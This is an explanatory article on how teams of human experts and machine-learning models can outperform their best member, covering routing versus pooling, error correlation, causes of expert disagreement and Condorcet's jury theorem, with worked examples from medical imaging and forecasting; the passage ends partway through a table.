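# Disagreement among human experts and the accuracy of human-AI teams

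## What is a team of experts and a model, and how is its gain measured?

Many professionals judge long series of similar cases. Radiologists decide whether X-ray images show a disease, moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, and lenders decide whether applicants are likely to repay. Experts often disagree about the same case. Machine-learning models now make the same judgements, and on many tasks they are about as accurate as a specialist, or more so. Researchers who work on human-AI teams study whether several experts and a model can together be right more often than any one of them, and what the team needs to know about its members to achieve this.

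An expert here is a person whose answers the team can use. The model is the machine member, and researchers call it a classifier when it chooses among fixed classes such as "disease" and "no disease". An answer to a case is a label. To count errors, researchers also need a reference label, the answer they treat as correct. For example, *Forming Effective Human-AI Teams* (Hemmer, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2022) used a collection of 4,374 chest X-rays in which three radiologists from a group of 22 separately labeled each image and a panel of three settled the reference label.

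Some reference labels are more trustworthy than others. *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) used the consensus of more than 30 volunteers as the correct label for a galaxy's shape, and the verdict of a pathologist with unlimited time as the correct label for a slide of lymph-node tissue. Both are still human judgements, made by more people or with more care than the judgements being tested.

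The data must also show who gave which answer. Some public datasets keep only a tally of labels for each case, and researchers cannot tell from a tally that a particular reader is weak on a particular kind of image. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) notes that much of the research also assumes the experts on duty later will be the same people whose answers trained the system. This assumption does not fit hospitals with rotating staff well.

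### Routing, pooling and the best member

A team can use its members in two basic ways, routing and pooling. In routing, also called deferral or allocation, each case goes to one member, who answers for the whole team. A trained component called the allocation system chooses that member. In pooling, several members answer the same case, and the team combines their answers by a vote, an average or a statistical model. A team can also mix the two. *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) describes a system that picks a small committee for each case and then combines its members' answers.

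A team achieves complementarity when it is more accurate than any of its members alone. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) write this condition for one human and one AI system as L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}, where L is a loss, such as the share of wrong answers. For larger teams, the minimum includes every member's loss. The best-member baseline is the accuracy of the most accurate single member, human or machine.

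A team's gain is measured against its best member rather than its average one because anyone with the records to build a team can also use them to find its best member, then give that member every case without an allocation system or a second opinion. The average member is a very low bar, since assigning cases at random would do as well. Comparing the team only with its humans is also too lenient when the model is stronger than they are, because the team's whole improvement may then come from copying the model some of the time.

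In much of the experimental record, whether combining people with AI shows a gain or a loss depends on the baseline. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, most of them with older predictive systems. People working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people working alone, but 0.23 below whichever of the two did better alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for studies of generative AI and extract their results, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. It found the same pattern, with combinations scoring 0.53 standard deviations above people alone and 0.35 below the better of the two.

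Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI alone, so most of these experiments could not have detected a failure of complementarity. The averages also cover very different tasks, including creative ones, and the results vary widely around them. This is why the averages are a weak basis for predicting how any particular team will do, though they do give a reason to insist on the stricter comparison.

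The definition has limits. Ferrario and colleagues point out that it describes a yes-or-no property that researchers can establish only afterwards, on cases with known answers. It is also purely relative, so a team that is right 50% of the time meets it if its two members are right 40% and 45% of the time on their own. The definition ignores the size of the gain and the hours of expert time used.

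### One hundred cases

In an invented example, two experts, A and B, and a model, M, each label the same 100 cases, and every case belongs to one of two classes. The cases can be sorted into eight groups by which of the three are right.

| Who is right | Cases | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and M | 58 | right |
| A and B only | 10 | right |
| A and M only | 9 | right |
| B and M only | 8 | right |
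| A only | 6 | wrong |
| B only | 2 | wrong |
| M only | 4 | wrong |
| Nobody | 3 | wrong |

Expert A is right on 58 + 10 + 9 + 6 = 83 cases. The corresponding sums are 78 for B and 79 for M. The best-member baseline is therefore 83, and the average member scores 80. A team that got 82 right would beat the average but do worse than A alone.

A majority vote is right wherever at least two members are, which is 58 + 10 + 9 + 8 = 85 cases. That is two more than A, the most accurate member, so the team shows complementarity. With two classes, adding M to the vote makes it a tie-breaker. A and B disagree on 25 cases, and M's vote matches the correct expert's on 17 of them, whereas always siding with A would have settled 15 correctly. M's accuracy on these contested cases is 68%, well below its overall 79%, but these are the only cases where its vote can change the outcome.

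At least one member is right on 97 cases. This share is the selection ceiling, the score of a perfect allocation system that always picks a member with the correct answer whenever there is one. More generally, Ferrario (2026) proves in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a procedure that only selects among its members' answers cannot do better than the best available answer on each case. This is because any answer it selects came from some member, so its loss on the case is at least the smallest loss among the members, and averaging over cases preserves the inequality.

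Pooling can sometimes exceed the ceiling. If one expert estimates a weight at 90 kilograms, another estimates it at 110, and the true weight is 100, the average is exactly right although both experts are wrong. Pooling can rarely do this when there are only two classes. On the three cases that nobody gets right, all three members give the same wrong answer, so a rule would have to overturn a unanimous team to be correct.

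Ferrario then uses the ceiling as the baseline for complementarity, which means that no routing system, even a perfect one, can count as complementary. He accepts both the ceiling and the best member as valid baselines for different questions. The best member is the natural baseline for deciding whether to run a team at all, because the alternative is usually one member doing all the work. The ceiling is more useful for measuring how much the team could still improve.

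Without the model, the ceiling falls to 93. Both experts are wrong on seven cases, and M is right on four of them. M's other 75 correct answers add nothing to the ceiling, because at least one expert is right on each of those cases. So a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much it can raise the ceiling here. A model right on only 50 cases would raise it to 100 if those 50 included all seven that both experts miss.

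### The same accuracies, different overlaps

None of the team's results can be calculated from the three accuracies (83, 78 and 79) alone. The results also depend on which cases each member gets wrong, and that can vary widely with the same three accuracies.

| How the errors fall | Best member | Majority vote | Selection ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested: M is right only where A is, B only where M is | 83 | 79 | 83 |
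| As in the example above | 83 | 85 | 97 |
| Independently of one another | 83 | about 90 | about 99 |
| Never two members wrong on the same case | 83 | 100 | 100 |

Voting lowers accuracy in the nested team, and even the best possible allocation system can do no better than sending every case to A. In the last team, a simple vote is always right. The members' individual scores alone are not enough to tell these teams apart.

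Error correlation measures the difference between them: how strongly one member's being wrong goes with another's being wrong. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, who studies pairs of language models, uses the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If p and q are the two members' accuracies and c is the share of cases that both get right, then

φ = (c − pq) / √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q)).

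The numerator compares the actual overlap with the overlap expected by chance, so φ is zero when the members' errors are independent and positive when they tend to err on the same cases. In the 100 cases, φ is 0.21 for A and B, 0.26 for B and M, and 0.09 for A and M. A and M together cover 95 cases, while A and B cover 93, even though B and M are almost equally accurate.

φ is hard to compare across pairs because its largest possible value depends on the two accuracies. Even if B were right only where A is, φ for that pair would reach 0.85, not 1. Ali therefore divides φ by its maximum. Across pairs drawn from ten language models, raw φ explained at most 9% of the variation in how much a weighted vote gained over the better model. Adjusted φ explained 67% on the benchmark of graduate-level questions where he fitted his method. These results are for pairs of language models, but the algebra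 is the same for people.

### From the ceiling to an actual gain

A gets 83 cases right and the ceiling is 97, so the team could get up to 14 more cases right than A alone. To gain all 14, an allocation system has to find the cases on which A is wrong and another team member is right, before anyone knows the reference label.

An allocation system can lower accuracy by moving the wrong cases. With only A and M, moving a case from A to M turns a wrong answer into a right one on 12 cases, turns a right answer into a wrong one on 16, and changes nothing on the other 72. Ali calls the first two outcomes rescue and damage, and shows that damage always exceeds rescue by exactly the gap in accuracy, here 83 − 79 = 4. Moving cases at random therefore lowers accuracy on average. A system that found eight of the 12 rescues but also moved eight of the damaging cases would score 83, the same as leaving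 every case with A. The larger the gap in accuracy, the more selective the system has to be.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at joint decisions. They sort cases by whether the human, the AI and the final decision are each right or wrong, then test separately whether the final decision beats the human and whether it beats the AI. Passing both tests depends on how often the final decision is right when only the human or only the AI is right, not just on whether such cases exist.

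Real data can look much less promising than the invented table. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared laypeople recruited online with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, on 952 test questions about knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. The human answer to each question was the majority answer of several participants. Both sides were right on 390 questions, only the model on 266, only the people on 85, and neither on 211. Accuracy was therefore 49.9% for the people and 68.9% for the model, and the selection ceiling was 77.8%.

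Routing each question according to how confident the humans and the model were reached 69.3% accuracy, 0.4 percentage points above the model alone, out of a possible gain of 8.9. The gain amounts to about four questions net, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from zero. The participants were also not specialists and trailed the model by 19 points, so this is a hard test of whether humans can contribute. The study does show that a team can have a ceiling well above its best member's accuracy and still gain almost nothing.

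### Where the idea came from

Work on such teams grew out of research on models that may decline to answer. In the older version, rejection learning, a model declines a case when it is unsure, and the penalty for declining is the same for every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that the person who then decides the case has weaknesses too. If a model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, but the doctor who would take over is even worse, the model should answer despite its doubts. Their alternative, learning to defer, takes the person's weaknesses into account. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave its training a firmer mathematical basis, and Wilder and colleagues trained a model to concentrate on the cases that people find hard.

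All three considered one model and one human decision-maker. Keswani and colleagues observed in 2021 that most workplaces have several experts, each with different strengths and biases, and that earlier systems assumed a single, fixed expert. Crowdsourcing researchers had long distributed tasks among many workers, but usually without a model that did most of the work. In 2022, Hemmer and colleagues described disagreement between experts as a resource that single-expert systems left unused, and attributed the disagreement to personal bias and differences in knowledge.

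## Why do experts disagree, and which differences can a team use?

At least three causes of disagreement matter in practice besides the bias and differences in knowledge that Hemmer and colleagues named. An expert may answer the same case differently on different days (noise), may know something about the case that a colleague does not, or may face a case that has no settled answer. A team has to tell these causes apart because they call for different remedies. Routing each case to a suitable expert can compensate for a knowledge gap but does little about noise. Averaging the experts' answers reduces noise, but it can also dilute the one opinion that is based on better information.

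### How often experts disagree

In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) had eight pathologists with 13 to 40 years of experience classify the same 792 suspicious skin lesions. The choices were invasive melanoma, melanoma in situ (an early form that has not spread below the outer layer of skin), mole and any other diagnosis. All eight pathologists agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. They disagreed most often about early melanomas. They were unanimous on 238 of the 373 moles but only 10 of the 73 melanomas in situ. No diagnosis had a majority for 34 of the 103 invasive melanomas up to a millimetre thick, compared with 3 of the 96 thicker ones.

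Overall agreement is much higher in breast screening, but readers still disagree about more than half of the women whom at least one of them wants to recall for tests. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, analysed the screening of 401,682 women in England. Two readers looked at each woman's mammograms and decided whether to recall her, without knowing the other's opinion. They agreed on 93.6% of women at first screenings and on 97.2% at later ones, when they could compare the images with older ones. Most mammograms contain nothing that would make a reader hesitate, which raises these figures. At first screenings, at least one reader wanted to recall 10,721 women, and the other reader disagreed about 5,542 of them (52%). At later screenings the share was 54%.

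A common correction for lucky agreement, Cohen's kappa, can mislead here. It is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If both readers had recalled women at random, at their actual recall rates, they would have agreed on about 83% of first screenings and 93% of later ones. Kappa, which adjusts for this chance agreement, is 0.62 for both, although the readers disagreed more than twice as often at first screenings. Quinn and colleagues advise against using kappa where one answer is rare. The full table of both readers' decisions is more useful to a team anyway.

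Lampert, Stumpf and Gançarski (2013), in *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation*, found far less agreement when people had to draw. Thirteen people marked every pixel they thought was part of a fissure in an aerial image of a landslide in the French Alps. All thirteen marked only 0.7% of the pixels that at least one of them had marked. This figure exaggerates their disagreement because fissures are only a few pixels wide, so a slightly different outline counts as disagreement over much of the fissure. Five geographers who outlined whole landslides on a satellite image agreed much more closely.

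The fissure annotators agreed most where the contrast was strong, and the four detection programs that Lampert and colleagues tested also did better on the fissures that more people had marked. These programs used older image-processing methods, but newer models could show the same pattern. A model that is good mainly at the obvious cases adds little to a team whose experts already agree on them.

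### Knowledge gaps

An expert with a knowledge gap does badly on one kind of case and normally on the rest. Overall accuracy hides this, but a team can find the gap by measuring accuracy separately for each kind of case. A small pilot, *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, did this for tiny calcium deposits that can signal breast cancer. Radiologists with up to ten years in their post had a sensitivity of 72.2%, and trainees 53.3%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the difference is quite uncertain.

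Routing is the natural remedy if the allocation system can recognise the kind of case before anyone has labeled it. The system also needs enough examples of each kind, because an expert can look weak on a small sample by chance. An expert who is right 80% of the time on every kind of case will score 65% or less on about 9% of batches of 20. With ten kinds of case and 20 examples of each, such an expert will more likely than not appear weak on at least one kind.

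Job titles are a poor substitute for this test. Two of the thirteen fissure annotators were geomorphologists who knew the site, five others knew something about fissures, and six had no background at all. Lampert and colleagues expected people with similar experience to mark the image in similar ways, but the annotators who marked it similarly had thoroughly mixed experience. Hemmer and colleagues cite this study for the claim that knowledge and bias drive disagreement. The study gives little support to the part about knowledge, but it isn't strong evidence against it either. Lampert and colleagues compared annotators with the group's own consensus, so a geomorphologist who correctly saw fissures that the beginners missed would have looked like an outlier.

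### Bias

Bias shows in the direction of an expert's errors. A per-class error table gives sensitivity, the share of positive cases that the expert catches, and specificity, the share of negative cases that they clear. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, one radiologist had a sensitivity of 81.5% and a specificity of 96.8%. Another caught a larger share of cancers but raised more false alarms, with a sensitivity of 89.1% and a specificity of 90.8%.

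Two of the five geographers who mapped landslides differed in a similar way. One marked 75% of the area that at least half the group had marked, and 93% of what this geographer marked fell inside that area. The other marked 97% of the area, but only 74% of what they marked fell inside it. All five were familiar with landslide mapping, so different standards for what counts as a landslide seem a likelier explanation than missing knowledge.

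When all the experts label the same cases, a team can see differences in their lean even without reference labels. The eight pathologists' rates of diagnosing melanoma in situ ranged from 4.7% to 18.6% on the same lesions. That range is too wide for them all to be using the same standard, but the rates alone can't show whose standard is right. A lean that every expert shares doesn't show up as disagreement.

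If an expert gives a score, the team can correct a lean towards positive or negative answers by moving the cut-off between them. If the expert only answers yes or no, the team can correct less. Suppose an expert catches 95% of positives and correctly clears 70% of negatives. If half of all cases are positive, as might happen in a clinic full of sick patients, the expert's positive answers are right 76% of the time and the negative answers 93%, so the team's best guess is to follow the expert either way. If only one case in ten is positive, as might happen in a screening programme, a positive answer is right just 26% of the time, and the team should not act on it without a second opinion.

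English screening guidelines recommend pairing readers who recall few women with readers who recall many, so that they balance each other. Quinn and colleagues found the lowest agreement when both readers had high recall rates. Readers who recall too many women apparently do not recall the same extra women, so a second reader can filter out many of their false alarms.

An expert may also lean toward one answer because of a knowledge gap. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu studied radiologists who received patients more or less at random but differed widely in how often they diagnosed pneumonia. Economists had usually explained such differences by preferences, such as a greater fear of missing the disease. Chan and colleagues also allowed for differences in skill. Skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases, according to SIEPR, the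 Stanford institute where two of the three researchers are fellows.

Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* links radiologists' skill to how readily they diagnose pneumonia. Radiologists regard a missed case as worse than an unnecessary treatment, so the less skilled among them diagnose more patients. Telling a less skilled radiologist to diagnose fewer would probably lead to more missed cases. A team can distinguish low skill from a mere leaning towards "positive" by comparing experts who see similar patients. An expert who only leans towards "positive" should miss fewer cases than colleagues do, so one who diagnoses more patients and still misses more cases is less skilled, and routing or training is a better remedy than asking for fewer diagnoses.

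### Noise

The direct test for noise is to give the same expert the same case twice. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists on a training programme scored the same 15 samples on two different days for PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors choose a treatment. Over 4,441 pairs of readings, they repeated their answer 95.9% of the time when the cut-off for a positive result was 1%, and 91.4% of the time when it was 50%. At the higher cut-off, 171 answers changed from negative to positive and 207 changed the other way. Noise would produce roughly this balance, whereas a change of standard would push most answers in one direction. If some pathologists remembered their first answers, the true noise is higher.

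The 8.6% of answers that changed between readings at the higher cut-off give a rough range for the noise. If e is the chance that a reading departs from the pathologist's usual answer, two independent readings differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If the noise were spread evenly over all samples, e would be 4.5%, and taking the majority of repeated readings would remove most of it. At the other extreme, if the pathologists were perfectly consistent on most samples but chose between two answers at random, with equal odds, on 17% of them, 8.6% of readings would be off. Taking the majority would not help in that case, because the majority of several random answers is also random. The team could still use repeat readings to identify borderline samples and order another test for them.

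Repeat readings by the same expert are more informative when compared with the disagreement between colleagues. Suppose that each expert has a fixed probability p of calling a given case positive. Two answers from the same expert differ, on average, at a rate of 2E[p(1 − p)]. Two answers from different experts differ at that rate plus 2Var(p), with the variance taken across experts. If experts disagree with their colleagues no more often than with themselves, the second term is zero, and there are no stable differences between them that a team could use for routing or correction. Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022), in *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between‑expert disagreement*, studied how the two kinds of disagreement are related case by case, whereas earlier research had looked mostly at what makes individuals or situations inconsistent.

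Averaging reduces noise because independent errors partly cancel, but the ratings must contain some signal. Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker (2022), in *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?*, repeated the labelling of nine sets of test items, each time taking the majority vote of five paid online workers. For three of the sets, the votes from the two rounds matched no better than chance. For averages, the standard formula gives the mean of k ratings a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of a single rating. Averaging five ratings raises a reliability of 0.4 to 0.77 but leaves a reliability of zero unchanged. The workers were not specialists and the items were unusually hard, so this is a worst case. In a small follow-up, better-qualified workers gave more reliable labels throughout, which suggests that the low reliability was partly due to a lack of knowledge.

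### Information that only one expert has

Two careful and unbiased experts can disagree because they have different information about a case. From the labels alone, this looks much like a knowledge gap, since one expert does better on some cases. A team can distinguish the two by giving every expert the same information and measuring again, because an advantage that came from extra information shrinks. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of this kind with professional radiologists. Contextual information improved their performance on average, while predictions from an AI system did not.

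The benefit of extra information can depend on the kind of case. In *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, eight experienced readers judged mammograms with and without the women's earlier images. The earlier images clearly improved accuracy for architectural distortions, which are places where the normal tissue pattern looks pulled out of shape. Accuracy did not clearly change for other lesions, though eight readers are too few to rule out a modest change.

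Missing information may also account for some of the disagreement over melanoma. The eight pathologists on the panel had basic details about the patient but no special stains and no photographs of the lesion on the skin. In 11 cases all eight contradicted the hospital's own pathologist, who may have had evidence that they lacked. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because they were all missing the same evidence. At one hospital the local diagnoses matched the panel's 94% of the time, against 81% to 83% at the other large centres. That hospital routinely stains difficult lesions, passes on microscope findings from before the operation and requires two people to confirm each melanoma. The comparison can't show whether the higher match rate came from one of these practices, a combination of them or differences between patients.

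### How much error comes from each source

Forecasting researchers have gone furthest in measuring these parts separately. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the split with a forecaster who must give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both come up heads. A forecaster who knows nothing else should say 0.25. One who learns the result of the first toss will say 0 or 0.5, and this variation reflects information because it follows the outcome. One who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 0.36, which is bias. One who hears about an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first will also say 0 or 0.5, but that variation is noise.

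In their model an event happens when a hidden quantity Z\*, scaled to have a variance of 1, is above zero. The forecaster's reading of the evidence is Z. Then

- bias = E[Z] − E[Z\*]
- information = Cov(Z, Z\*)
- noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z\*)

The method needs predictions about many events because these quantities can't be estimated from a single forecast. Satopää and colleagues applied it to a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They measured error by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). For forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known, removing all the noise would have cut the error by about 50%. Removing bias and supplying full information would each have cut it by about 25%. A course that taught people to avoid judgmental biases hardly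 changed their bias, but it reduced their error by 6% to 10% by making their forecasts less noisy.

These proportions come from political forecasting, and there is no particular reason to expect the same ones in radiology. "Noise" also has a broader meaning here than in a repeat-reading test. A forecaster who always relies on the same irrelevant clue counts as noisy in this model, but would give the same answer if shown the case again. Repeat readings would not reveal that part of the error, but averaging forecasts would still reduce it if other forecasters relied on different clues.

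*Decomposing the effects of crowd-wisdom aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of combining forecasts and found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, whereas prediction markets and some statistical methods also reduce bias and bring scattered information together. The coin example shows why averaging falls short. If one forecaster sees the first toss come up heads and another sees the second come up heads, each says 0.5 and so does their average, even though their combined information shows that the answer is 1.

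### Cases with no settled answer

*Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) argues that people often disagree because an item is ambiguous or the categories are unclear. In one task, people chose the relation between a drug and a disease in a sentence about erythromycin failing to treat syphilis. A reader could defend "treats", since that was the drug's purpose, or "contraindicates", since it failed. In another example, ten people described a sound. Five wrote "animal", three "dog barking" and two "walking". A majority vote would keep only "animal", though nobody was wrong. Dumitrache and colleagues instead keep every answer and give higher scores to those that more people chose.

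Such cases can be recognized because even the strongest experts disagree on them, and still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Each expert may be perfectly consistent, which distinguishes the disagreement from noise. Melanoma in situ is a plausible example, with a kappa of 0.43 against 0.73 to 0.81 for the other three categories, but the missing stains could explain some of the gap. The sensible remedies are to define the categories better, order another test or report the split. Routing and voting will produce an answer, but it can be called accurate only by comparison with a reference label that other experts would dispute.

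### Two experts who lean in opposite directions

In an invented example, half the cases are positive. Expert A correctly identifies 95% of positives and 70% of negatives, and expert B identifies 70% and 95%, so each is right 82.5% of the time. Their errors are independent given the true label.

On a positive case, both experts are right with probability 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5% and both are wrong with probability 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5%. They disagree on the other 32%. The figures for negative cases are the same. When A and B agree, they are almost always right, but when they disagree, their answers give no information about which of them is right. Usually A says "positive" and B says "negative", and this happens equally often in positive and negative cases. The team can only toss a coin when they disagree, so its overall accuracy is 66.5 + 16 = 82.5%, the same accuracy as either expert alone.

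If a model that is right 80% of the time is used only to break the ties, the team reaches 66.5 + 0.8 × 32 = 92.1%. The model is the least accurate of the three, but it adds almost ten points because it is used only where the experts disagree.

If both experts instead lean like A, the team can correct for their lean by answering "positive" only when both do. It then catches 0.95² = 90.25% of positives and clears 1 − 0.30² = 91% of negatives, or 90.6% overall. The experts disagree on about 26% of cases, where the rule answers "negative" and is right nearly 82% of the time. Giving those cases to the model would lower overall accuracy slightly, to 90.2%, because "negative" is still more likely to be correct even when the model says "positive".

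The same arithmetic applies to other kinds of difference. In the table, every expert is right 82.5% of the time. An expert with a knowledge gap is always right on 65% of cases and guesses on the rest. The model is right 80% of the time on every kind of case, and its errors are independent of the experts'. We assume the allocation system recognises the cases that fall into a gap.

| How the two experts differ | Cases they disagree on | Best score without the model | Best score with it |
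|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite leans | 32.0% | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| No lean, independent noise | 28.9% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| The same lean | 25.8% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| Gaps on different kinds of case | 35.0% | 100% | 100% |
| A gap on the same kind of case | 17.5% | 82.5% | 93.0% |

How much a model can help a pair of experts depends less on how often they disagree than on how they differ and whether the team already has a rule that uses that difference. The pair that disagrees most gains nothing from the model, because each expert can judge the cases the other can't. The model helps most with the pair that disagrees least, but only if it decides every case on which both experts are guessing. If it decided only the cases where they disagree, the team would reach 87.8%, because two people who are both guessing agree half the time and the model would miss those cases.

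The breast-screening records resemble the pair with the same lean. Of the 5,542 women at first screenings whom only one reader wanted to recall, 131 were diagnosed with cancer by the end of their next screening. A rule of never recalling on a split vote would therefore have been right for nearly 98% of these women, and a model would struggle to be more accurate, but the rule would have missed the 131. A missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary recall, so a model that could identify many of those women would be valuable even if it made more errors in total than the rule.

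## Should a case go to one expert, or should opinions be pooled?

Pooling opinions improves accuracy when the team members' errors cancel out. Sending each case to one member helps when features available to the allocation system, such as the body part in an X-ray, predict which member will be right. A team can meet one condition without the other.

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) found much the same division in a wider literature. Methods that reliably combine several predictors either rely on the predictors being independent or learn from past cases which one to trust and when. Peng and colleagues recommend the second approach for people working with AI, because nobody can guarantee that a person and an algorithm err independently.

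A simple majority vote takes more expert time than routing a case to one expert, but it doesn't require a record of anyone's past performance. Routing works only if someone first finds out which kinds of cases each expert is good at.

### Specialists and generalists

Two invented teams show how much the choice can matter. Each has three experts, and every case has two possible answers.

In the first team, each specialist is always right on a different third of the cases and guesses on the rest. A specialist working alone is right on 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 66.7% of cases. On any given case, one member knows the answer and the other two guess, so a majority vote fails only when both guesses are wrong, which happens a quarter of the time. The vote is therefore right on 75% of cases. An allocation system that always sends each case to the right specialist scores 100%.

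In the second team, each of the three generalists is right 80% of the time on every kind of case, and their errors are random and independent. A majority vote is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Routing each case to one generalist is right only 80% of the time, because nothing about a case predicts who will be wrong.

| | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| One member alone | 66.7% | 80% |
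| Majority vote | 75% | 89.6% |
| Best possible routing by kind of case | 100% | 80% |
| Selection ceiling | 100% | 99.2% |
| Cases with a split vote | 75% | 48% |

The selection ceiling is the accuracy a team would reach if each case went to an expert who gets it right, whenever there is one. It is nearly the same for the specialists and the generalists, but only the specialists can reach it by routing. All three generalists are wrong on just 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases, but their errors are random, so an allocation system can't predict which of them will be right on a given case.

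Real allocation systems make mistakes. Suppose one sends a case to the right specialist with probability q and otherwise to a guesser. Its accuracy is q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2, which exceeds the vote's 75% when q is greater than one half. Choosing a specialist at random gives q = 1/3, so the system has to do considerably better than chance to beat the vote. At q = 1/2, it matches the vote's accuracy with a third of the expert time.

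The specialists could also pool their answers better by each stating a probability. If the guessers give 50%, the average always leans towards the specialist who knows, and the team scores 100% without an allocation system. This works as long as the guessers claim less than 75% confidence. MindBlog (2017) reproduces the summary of a visual-search study in which averaging people's confidence did better than majority voting. The researchers expect the result to apply wherever the few members with high expertise change from one decision to the next.

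The model used with the earlier pairs of experts, which is right 80% of the time and errs independently of them, would improve the specialists' vote but not the generalists'. When the specialists split two to one, their majority is right only two-thirds of the time, so the team does better if the model decides those cases. The specialists are unanimous in the other 25% of cases and always right when they are, so this raises the team's accuracy from 75% to 25 + 0.8 × 75 = 85%. When the generalists split, their majority is right 80% of the time, as often as the model, so letting the model decide leaves the team's accuracy at 89.6%.

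### Condorcet's jury theorem

The generalists' vote is a small example of a result that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it in modern terms. If all voters have the same probability of being right, that probability is greater than one half, and each voter is right or wrong independently of the others, then a majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (of odd size). The probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

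The first part follows from adding two voters to a group of 2m + 1. They can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote and both of them oppose its majority. If both are right, they rescue a wrong decision, and if both are wrong, they spoil a right one. The net change in accuracy is

C(2m + 1, m) × [p(1 − p)]^(m+1) × (2p − 1),

where C(2m + 1, m) is the number of ways to choose m voters out of 2m + 1. The change is positive whenever p is above one half. Five generalists would reach 94.2% and nine would reach 98.0%. Nine voters who are each right 60% of the time reach only 73.3%. If p is below one half, each extra pair makes the group worse.

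*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) adds that when such voters choose between two equally likely answers, no other way of combining their votes makes fewer errors.

The size of the majority is also informative. If it leads by d votes, it is right with probability

1 / (1 + [(1 − p)/p]^d).

The reliability of a majority vote depends only on its margin, so a vote of eight to six is as trustworthy as a vote of two to zero. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority vote is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split eight to six. Three generalists who agree are right 98.5% of the time, whereas a two-to-one vote is no more reliable than one generalist's opinion. If a team can get only a few extra opinions, they are best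 used on close votes.

Condorcet's theorem assumes that all voters are equally accurate, so it does not directly show when a mixed group beats its best member. With three independent voters, the majority overrules the best member only when the other two agree on the opposite answer. The pair is more likely to be right in those cases, and voting therefore beats the best member, if the product of the pair's odds exceeds the best member's odds, where a voter with accuracy p has odds of p/(1 − p). Two colleagues who are each right 70% of the time have combined odds of (7/3)² = 5.4, so voting with them improves on the best member only if that member's accuracy is below 84.5%. If the best member is right 90% of the time, voting lowers the team's accuracy to 86.8%.

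Experts' average accuracy isn't enough to decide whether to pool their opinions either. *More, better or different?* (2024) compares two three-person juries, each with an average accuracy of 70%. If all three jurors are right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If two are always right and the third is right 10% of the time, the majority is always right. The third juror contributes nothing to that result, and asking either of the other two alone would work just as well.

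### What correlated votes do to the theorem

The theorem's least realistic assumption is that votes are independent. Experts who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes because they learned from the same textbooks or are looking at the same blurred image. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, common causes like these usually make votes positively correlated.

Even a weak correlation between experts' errors can remove the benefit of a large group. Suppose that each expert follows the same guideline on a separate random 40% of cases and judges the rest independently, and that the guideline and the independent judgements are each right 80% of the time. Each expert is then right 80% of the time, and the error correlation between any two is only 0.4² = 0.16. When the guideline is right about a case, each expert is right with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 88%.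 When it is wrong, this falls to 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, so the majority of a very large group will almost always be wrong. Because the guideline is wrong in 20% of cases, the group's majority is right about 80% of the time, the same as a single expert.

| Number of experts | Vote if errors are independent | Vote with the shared guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
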